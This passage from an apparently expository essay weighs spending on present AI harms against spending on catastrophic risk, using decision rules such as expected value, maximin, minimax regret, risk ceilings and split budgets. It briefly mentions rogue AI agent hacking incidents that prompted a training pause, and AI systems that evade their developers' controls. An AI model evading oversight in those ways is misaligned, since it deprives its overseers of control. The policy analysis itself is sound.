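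A few days is also a poor measure of the delay's value, which depends on its purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, it lowers the chance of an irreversible loss, which is valuable even if the next model arrives on the same date. But if the purpose is to give researchers time to learn how to control much stronger systems, two or three days is close to nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judges the 14-day wait by this second purpose. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to about 85.

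An option to stop is valuable only if someone will use it when bad news arrives. There is some evidence that companies will. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its AI agents, and that one other leading company had already disclosed such a pause. These were short pauses after visible incidents, so they are weaker evidence about whether a company would stop because of a danger it had only predicted.

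Option value can also be an argument against slowing down. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and a country that has lost its lead can't use it to gain time later. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. By the rough estimate above, a ten-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 5 percentage points to save more present lives than it lost. Whether that is plausible depends on how high the risk is and how much researchers would learn during the delay.

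### When preventing one disaster is better than preventing two

Measures against different catastrophes can also affect one another through their costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a country can be right to prevent only one of two catastrophes even when preventing either on its own would be worth the cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption today is 1, η is 2, and nobody discounts the future. Welfare at consumption c is then −1 ÷ c, and total welfare is today's welfare plus future welfare. If people do nothing, future consumption is a quarter of today's and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

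Preventing one catastrophe raises future consumption to a half and welfare to −3, before counting the cost. People would give up as much as 40% of their present and future consumption for this, because −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5, which is welfare if neither catastrophe is prevented. Preventing both raises welfare to −2, for which they would give up as much as 60%, because −2 ÷ 0.4 = −5. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%.

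| Choice | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The second measure does less good than the first. If one catastrophe has halved consumption, the other cuts it from a half to a quarter, which lowers future welfare from −2 to −4. If people have prevented the first, the second cuts consumption from 1 to a half, which lowers future welfare only from −1 to −2. After paying for the first measure, people would give up only a third of their remaining consumption for the second. That is less than the 35% it costs, so the second is not worth buying. If each measure cost 30%, they should prevent both catastrophes.

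Starting with the best project and working down the list isn't safe either. The only sure method is to compare every combination. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, again with η at 2. Preventing the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Preventing each of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If people could prevent only one, they should choose the first, but their best choice overall is to prevent the other two and accept the first.

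None of this matters for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. Paying for the safety tests doesn't make people noticeably poorer when they consider the fraud unit, so the two compete only because the agency's budget is fixed. But spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, as in Jones's later model, would raise the standard that measures against pandemics or nuclear war have to meet.

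Many small projects can add up to a large one. Suppose a country faces a long list of dangers, each worth 2% of consumption to remove and costing 1.5%. It should remove 17 of them if η is 2, but only 6 if η is 4. A long list can also crowd out a large project. If η is 4 and there are dozens of small dangers, each worth 1% of consumption to remove and costing 0.5%, then spending 5% of consumption to avert a large catastrophe is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least about 8.7%. Present harms from AI are not yet on this scale. Half a percent of US consumption is more than $90 billion a year, and AI-aided fraud costs $6.3 billion even on the Consumer Federation of America's estimate.

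Martin and Pindyck find the same interdependence when a measure makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't eliminate the risk. The interdependence disappears when η is 1, so each project can then be evaluated on its own, as usual.

The model's catastrophes make people poorer, so its results have limited application to extinction. In the two-period example, preventing a catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption if another one is coming but only 33% if it is the sole danger, because people made poorer by the other catastrophe need the protection more. A danger that might kill everyone instead lowers the value of preventing other catastrophes, because there may be nobody left to protect.

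### Present harms that make a catastrophe more likely

Present harms may also contribute to catastrophes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, a sudden and decisive event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a related danger called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people in these roles, that incentive weakens, and people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power.

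*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more broadly that harms from existing AI can magnify dangers that have other causes. If people no longer trust official announcements, for example, a government will find it harder to stop an epidemic.

A small effect of this kind could matter more than the direct harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a severe AI crisis in the next decade, and working institutions would contain nine out of ten such crises. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. If ten years of fraud and faked documents weakened institutions so that they contained only 88% of crises, the chance would rise to 0.12%. If a catastrophe does $100 trillion of damage, that increase of 0.02 percentage points adds $20 billion to the expected loss. A fraud unit that prevented a tenth of one year's fraud might prevent a hundredth of that added loss, or $200 million,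 which is more than twice the $89 million it saves directly by the FBI's count.

The fall from 90% to 88% is invented, and nobody has measured anything like it. The 2022 paper calls for quantitative estimates. The effect could even be the opposite, because banks that have spent years detecting cloned voices may cope better in a crisis. An average is also misleading if harm builds up to a threshold, since one more fraud does almost nothing in most years but does great harm when institutions are close to failing. An analyst should therefore report the indirect benefit separately from the direct one. Otherwise the estimated value of the fraud unit, as well as the safety tests, could depend on a guess about catastrophe.

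A measure is easier to justify when it reduces both kinds of harm. Amodei's proposed law would make companies publicly disclose serious incidents involving their most advanced models. These reports could warn banks about a new type of fraud and reveal an AI system that evades its developers' controls. Suppose a reporting system costs $50 million and prevents $30 million of ordinary losses. To pay for itself, it then has to lower the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by only 1 in 5 million, compared with 1 in 2 million if it prevented no ordinary losses. It would also have option value, because regulators can respond only to incidents they know about. But a rule limited to serious incidents would miss most wrongful refusals, which do moderate harm to one person at a time.

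Legal liability also covers both kinds of harm, but it works less well for catastrophes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new legislation should not weaken liability, and that liability isn't enough by itself. A company can compensate fraud victims, but one worth $1 trillion can't pay for $100 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage risks on that scale.

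Other measures reduce one kind of harm and increase the other. Amodei thinks carefully built AI systems will be among the best defences against misuse. If he is right, a rule that slows the development of dangerous systems may also delay tools that would help banks stop fraud.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The critics who want present harms put first also suspect that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers published their plans in advance. The participants were from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised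 its benefits.

People were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Gilardi says in a University of Zurich summary that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of concern, at least in the short time after they read a headline. It is weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry more about both dangers at once, but an agency has to divide its investigators' hours between them unless legislators give it more money or a separate budget for each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise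 and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Records of how agencies and research funders divided their money before and after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023 would test that claim more directly than a survey can.

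## Ranking two AI measures under different decision rules

An agency needs a rule for dividing its money between present harms and a possible catastrophe. A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Two measures cost $1 billion each, and the government can afford only one. Measure P prevents $3 billion of losses from present harms. Measure T addresses tail risk and lowers by Δp the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans.

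At a VSL of $10 million, those lives are worth $3,300 trillion, so lowering the chance by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion. T's benefits exceed its cost if Δp is above about 3 in 10 million, and T ranks above P if Δp is above about 9 in 10 million.

### How ordinary adjustments change the order

If Δp is exactly one in a million, T leads by only $0.3 billion, and either of two routine adjustments reverses the order.

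| Adjustment | Benefit of P | Benefit of T if Δp is 1 in a million | Δp at which T overtakes P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | $3.3 billion | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Discount T by ten years at 3% | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | 1 in 820,000 |
| Weight P's benefits by 2.6 | $7.9 billion | $3.3 billion | 1 in 420,000 |
| Both | $7.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 1 in 310,000 |

The distributional weight of 2.6 is for victims on half the median income, and it doesn't apply to deaths valued at a single national VSL. The discounting is also open to dispute. If the VSL rises by 2% a year along with incomes, T is worth $2.99 billion after discounting, which makes the two measures almost equal.

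Together these adjustments move the point where T overtakes P by a factor of about 3.5. Disagreement about Δp has a far larger effect. T is worth $0.03 billion to someone who puts Δp at 1 in 100 million, and $330 billion to someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000.

To test whether the catastrophe figures dominate the ranking, suppose P's benefit could be anything from $1.5 billion, if the measure works half as well as planned, to the weighted $7.9 billion. P then ranks first whenever Δp is below 1 in 2.2 million, and T ranks first whenever it is above 1 in 420,000. Better evidence about present harms can change the decision only between those points, which differ by a factor of five, while the full range of Δp spans a factor of ten thousand. By contrast, moving Δp from one end of its range to the other reverses the ranking at every plausible value of P's benefit. The catastrophe figures therefore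 almost dominate the ranking.

If experts form two camps, one convinced that Δp is zero and the other that it is 1 in 100,000, the ranking of T and P depends entirely on which camp is right. T is worth nothing if the first camp is right and $33 billion if the second is, and every plausible figure for P lies between the two.

### Expected value

When nobody knows which camp is right, the government can at least rule out some options. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) start by discarding any option that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Decision theorists call such an option "dominated", which is different from a dominated ranking. Spending nothing is dominated because P is better in both cases. P and T both remain. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining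 options, but no single best one.

| Choice | Net benefit if Δp is 0 | Net benefit if Δp is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| P | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| T | −$1 billion | $32 billion |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The expected-value rule requires a probability for each column. If q is the chance that Δp is 1 in 100,000, T's expected benefit is $33 billion × q, which is more than P's $3 billion if q is above about 9%. With the distributional weight, q must be above 24%.

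The main objection is that nobody has a sound basis for choosing q. An official who sets q at 5% will fund P, and one who sets it at 20% will fund T. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainties without them.

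Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, replies that even doing nothing implies a judgment about the odds, so it is sensible to improve a poor estimate. Sunstein accepts that we can infer probabilities from people's choices, but points out that we can also infer them from how two Labradors behave around cars. He is right that a choice can imply a probability without making it well founded, but the government still faces the same decision.

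Phillips-Robins also suggests treating spectacular claims with more suspicion than modest ones. Suppose an official knows from experience that $1 billion programmes usually yield about $2 billion in benefits, with a standard deviation of $2 billion. The official then averages this figure with the estimate for each new programme, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. This is the standard Bayesian calculation if both uncertainties follow a bell curve.

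| Measure | Claimed benefit | Standard deviation of the claim | Benefit after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| T | $3.3 billion | $3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| T | $33 billion | $30 billion | $2.1 billion |
| T | $330 billion | $300 billion | $2.0 billion |

The more T's supporters claim, the less the official believes T is worth, because larger claims are less precise. This protects the government against wild promises, but it would also lead the government to reject a measure that really was worth $33 billion. Under a bell curve with these figures, such a measure is practically impossible, since it lies more than 15 standard deviations from the average. With a fat-tailed curve, the large claims would count for much more. The official's scepticism therefore depends on an assumption about how often programmes turn out to be extraordinarily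 good.

### Maximin

*Maximin* uses no probabilities and picks the option with the best worst-case result. P's worst result is a net benefit of $2 billion and T's is a net loss of $1 billion, so maximin picks P.

Under maximin, the government would still pick P even if new research convinced everyone that T was 99% likely to work. According to *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner using maximin keeps a known policy over an uncertain one that might turn out worse, whatever the evidence. The government would therefore have no reason to pay for research on T unless the research could rule out failure.

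Maximin also requires giving up large gains to avoid small losses. Sunstein imagines a new technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, which maximin would require banning.

Maximin, which people who worry about catastrophes often favour, rejects the safety measure T here because the table counts only the gains and losses that each measure causes. If the analyst also counts the danger itself, maximin picks T. When Δp is zero, there is no danger. When Δp is 1 in 100,000, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and T removes a tenth of it. The expected loss is then $330 billion if the government does nothing, $328 billion if it funds P and $298 billion if it funds T. This is the worse case for both measures, and maximin picks T because its loss is smaller.

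Finally, the analyst could compare actual outcomes instead of averages. The worst outcome under either measure is that everyone dies, because T makes the catastrophe less likely but can't rule it out. With P, the government prevents some fraud before then, so P again ranks higher under maximin. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that because no available pandemic policy eliminates the worst case, comparing only worst cases can't determine which policy to adopt.

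Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a hidden defect that harms millions. Maximin would rule out the drug. Sunstein answers that the objection assumes known probabilities, and that people can't be too averse to a risk whose size nobody knows. That defence is fair when nothing is known, but regulators seldom know so little, as Sunstein agrees.

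### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best choice the government could have made if it had known the truth. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two agree only in special cases.

If Δp turns out to be zero, P was the right choice, and a government that chose T is $3 billion worse off than if it had chosen P. That difference is its regret. If Δp is 1 in 100,000, T was the right choice, and the regret from choosing P is $30 billion. The largest possible regret is $30 billion for P and $3 billion for T, so a government following the rule would choose T.

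Minimax regret avoids one of maximin's faults, because the existing danger adds the same amount to both options and cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the answer. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with maximin, which here means choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost, and 0.329 with minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost would give 0.325, so in this simple setting minimax regret does only slightly worse by ignoring the probabilities.

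Minimax regret does so well there partly because the scenarios were equally likely. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* shows that, in a choice between a known policy and an uncertain one, minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value with the uncertain policy valued at the midpoint of its range. T's benefit lies between zero and $33 billion, so using minimax regret is equivalent to valuing T at $16.5 billion, or setting q at 50%. Sunstein rejects the old principle of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely because it is arbitrary, but minimax regret implicitly applies that principle here.

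The top of the range then determines the choice. If the more optimistic camp put Δp at only 1 in a million, the midpoint would be $1.65 billion and the rule would pick P. It switches to T when the top of the range passes 1 in 550,000. An expert who wants the government to fund T only has to persuade others that a large effect should be included among the possibilities, even if it is unlikely. Anderson and Zachary write that planners who use such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with "a similarly arbitrary choice" of a few scenarios.

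Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody will choose can also change which of the others ranks first. Suppose a measure F would scrap all existing AI safety rules. It would gain $35 billion if there is no danger (Δp is zero) and lose $1 trillion if there is.

| Choice | Regret if Δp is 0 | Regret if Δp is 1 in 100,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $33 billion | $30 billion | $33 billion |
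| T | $36 billion | 0 | $36 billion |
| F | 0 | $1,032 billion | $1,032 billion |

F has by far the largest regret, so the government won't choose it. But including F raises T's largest regret above P's, so the rule now picks P. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this. A company that expected to win the contract for P could propose F just to keep T from being chosen.

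The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) answers that a rule should be judged by how much welfare people lose when it violates an abstract condition, not by whether it satisfies the condition. In this example, if each value of Δp is equally likely, switching from T to P lowers the expected net benefit from $15.5 billion to $2 billion. An agency could refuse to consider frivolous proposals, but then someone would have to decide which ones are frivolous.

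### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that governments should guard against the worst case wherever a catastrophe could happen. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all.

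Only the last of these is a reason to depart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The other two explain why governments might fail to act on it. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive under four conditions. Not all of these are reasons to depart from conventional cost-benefit analysis either, because under two of them it might support eliminating the worst case anyway. The other two are fat tails and a complete lack of probabilities.

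For the case without probabilities, Sunstein builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited people who can't estimate the odds, face some outcomes they could hardly accept, and care little about gains beyond the minimum they can be sure of. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, turned this into a precautionary principle for threats such as climate change. Sunstein objects that real precautions usually require people to give up things they care about. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. He therefore recommends roughly comparing how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other with how much people would lose by avoiding it.

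T makes the catastrophe less likely but doesn't eliminate it. If it did, the comparison would be easy, because the government would be giving up $3 billion of benefits from P to remove any possibility of 330 million deaths. But a measure that lowered the chance by only 1 in 100 million would also make the catastrophe less likely. To avoid wasting $1 billion on such a measure, officials need at least a rough idea of Δp, which they don't have.

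The principle also needs a way to exclude far-fetched dangers. Gardiner limits it to realistic threats. Phillips-Robins objects that officials can't decide whether a threat is realistic without judging its probability, and that they might as well use that probability in a cost-benefit analysis. This objection is slightly overstated, because someone can be confident that a danger is more likely than one in a billion without having any idea whether it is 1% or 20%. But the dispute over T is entirely about probabilities between zero and 1 in 100,000, so that kind of confidence doesn't help.

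The principle also cannot easily rank one catastrophe against another. AI might cause a disaster, but it might also help cure the worst diseases, so building it and banning it could each leave people exposed to something terrible. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and other serious dangers that it knows are likely. If the society buys protection against every possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left to spend on the likely dangers. If each precaution cost as much as T, 1,000 of them would cost $1 trillion.

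Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about its probability. Such a duty would make it harder for a government to ignore the danger, but a government that already spends something on AI safety couldn't use it to decide whether to spend the next $1 billion on T.

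Sunstein offers no simple rule for the hardest cases and concludes that "some kind of judgment must be made", though he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. That view amounts to a preference for T and a willingness to accept too much precaution in exchange for peace of mind.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tests each policy in many possible futures and looks for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Analysts have used it widely for climate and disaster planning. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends it for advanced AI because policies that depend on a single forecast tend to lead to gridlock when people disagree about the forecast, or fail when it is wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes such methods as largely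 untested in this field.

A small version of the test can use three values for P's benefit ($1.5 billion, $3 billion and $7.9 billion) and six for Δp (zero, 1 in 100 million, 1 in 10 million, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000). P is better in ten of the 18 resulting futures, and T is better in the other eight.

If the analyst instead spaces the values of Δp evenly, from zero to 1 in 10,000 in steps of 1 in 100,000, there are 33 futures and T is better in 30. The range and the evidence about the tests are the same, but the count changes because even spacing puts most of the futures where T works well, while tenfold steps put most of them where it doesn't. Counting futures is therefore an implicit way of assigning probabilities.

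The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) shows two ways to choose a winner from such a test. It calculates the regret of each candidate policy in 100 possible states of the world and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. As an alternative, it considers the policy with the smallest average regret. The first method is minimax regret and has the weaknesses of that rule. The second ranks policies in the same order as expected value would if each state had a 1% probability, because Anderson and Zachary show that minimising expected regret is equivalent to minimising expected cost.

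Supporters of robust decision making could reply that its purpose is to find where a policy fails and then improve the policy, not to count winners. T fails when Δp is below about 1 in a million, so the government could try to find out whether it is before committing itself. Suppose a $100 million trial would reveal whether Δp is zero or 1 in 100,000, and the government could then fund the better measure. Its net benefit would be $1.9 billion if Δp is zero and $31.9 billion if it is 1 in 100,000. The government would never be more than $100 million worse off than if it had known the truth from the start, which no rule for choosing between P and T without the trial can guarantee.

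This is the most useful thing the method offers, but only if such a trial is possible. A trial can show whether safety tests detect known faults, but it can't directly measure a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of an event that has never happened.

The futures also come from the analyst's own model, so they leave out whatever nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues argue that many of the worst harms from advanced AI may be ones nobody has foreseen, partly because people tend to infer future dangers from past experience. Running the model 10,000 times instead of 18 would not add these harms, because the model can't produce them.

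### A ceiling on risk

Some industries set a maximum acceptable risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

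A government could treat AI the same way. While the risk of catastrophe was above the ceiling, the government would put reducing it first, whatever else the money could do. Below the ceiling, it would use cost-benefit analysis to choose between measures like P and T. Officials would set the ceiling in advance, so a company couldn't look at its own risk estimate and then decide it was acceptable. A common ceiling would also encourage companies to spend consistently on different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

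But the government still has to know whether the risk is above the ceiling. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' median to about 1 in 2,600. Only the experts' figure is above the British nuclear limit. If the superforecasters are right, the government can compare P and T in the usual way, but if the experts are right, it must reduce the risk before it does anything about present harms. T wouldn't be nearly enough, because lowering a yearly risk of 1 in 2,600 by 1 in 100,000 removes less than 3% of it. The government would need far stronger measures to get below the ceiling, such as halting the development of the most powerful systems.

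Under a strict ceiling, a tiny difference in the estimated risk can also decide which measure the government chooses. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and T lowers the risk by 1 in 2 million. T is then worth $1.65 billion, and P is worth nearly twice as much. The government has to choose T if the estimated risk is 0.25% above the limit, because T brings it below the limit, but chooses P if the estimate is 0.25% below. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely. Koessler and colleagues recognise that such estimates are unreliable, and recommend that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They also warn that a ceiling gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

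Someone also has to decide what the ceiling covers. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. If each AI company had its own limit, the total risk could grow with the number of companies. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with rules that limit only how much risk a new system adds. The risk added by each release may look negligible while the total keeps growing.

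Choosing the level of the ceiling is the largest judgement. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mainly chosen such limits by looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries or doing a cost-benefit analysis. A regulator who copies a limit from nuclear power assumes that AI's benefits justify about as much risk as electricity's benefits do, and that a limit for deaths near one plant suits a danger that could kill everyone. Regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. If the government derives the ceiling from a cost-benefit analysis, it needs the prices and probabilities that the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

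Present harms could have a ceiling too. A government might decide, for example, that automated systems may wrongly refuse no more than 1% of qualified applicants. This would keep it from focusing only on unlikely catastrophes, and it would respect the view that some ways of treating people are unacceptable whatever the benefits. But if both ceilings were exceeded and the government could afford only one remedy, it would still have to choose between P and T.

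### Separate budgets

The government could also avoid the comparison by setting up separate funds for fraud and safety, and comparing measures only within each fund. With $1 billion in each, it would buy both P and T. Whatever the figures were, it could not spend all the money on one kind of harm.

There is a respectable argument for splitting money between two options when nobody knows which is better. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) discusses a planner who can divide a large group of similar people between two treatments. A planner who maximises expected value will generally give everyone the same treatment, while one who uses minimax regret may instead give some people each treatment.

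The same calculation works for P and T if the government can divide $1 billion between them and each measure's effect is proportional to its funding. Let t be the share that goes to T. If Δp is zero, the regret is $3 billion × t. If Δp is 1 in 100,000, it is $30 billion × (1 − t). The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at t = 91%. The maximum regret is then $2.7 billion, compared with $3 billion if the government gives everything to T.

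| Highest Δp that the government considers possible | Share of the money for T | Share for P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

T's share rises from almost nothing to almost everything as the estimate of the highest possible Δp increases a hundredfold, so the result is hardly a compromise. A government that wanted a more even split would have to justify it in some other way.

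Diminishing returns are a better justification. The first fraud investigators take the easiest cases, and the first safety researchers test for the most obvious faults. If later money does less good, a government that maximises expected value will also spend something on each. It should move money from one fund to the other until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. But finding that point requires comparing present harms with catastrophes, which the separate funds were meant to avoid.

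Splitting the money between two funds implies that comparison even if the government never makes it. Suppose the last $1 billion in the present-harm fund prevents $1.5 billion of losses, and safety researchers claim the last $1 billion in the catastrophe fund lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in a million. If the government thinks this split is right, it is valuing the claimed reduction at $1.5 billion instead of $3.3 billion. Either it values a life at about $4.5 million, or it thinks the reduction is less than half what the researchers claim. Both views are defensible, but taxpayers can't dispute them if they see only two budget lines.

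Legislators may still prefer separate funds for practical reasons. Both agencies can keep their staff and continue collecting evidence, even in years when one harm looks much less important than the other. The fraud unit, for example, would not close suddenly because of a new estimate of Δp. To avoid keeping the same split out of habit, the legislature could require each fund to publish what its last few projects cost and achieved, and could calculate every few years the value that the split implies for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk.
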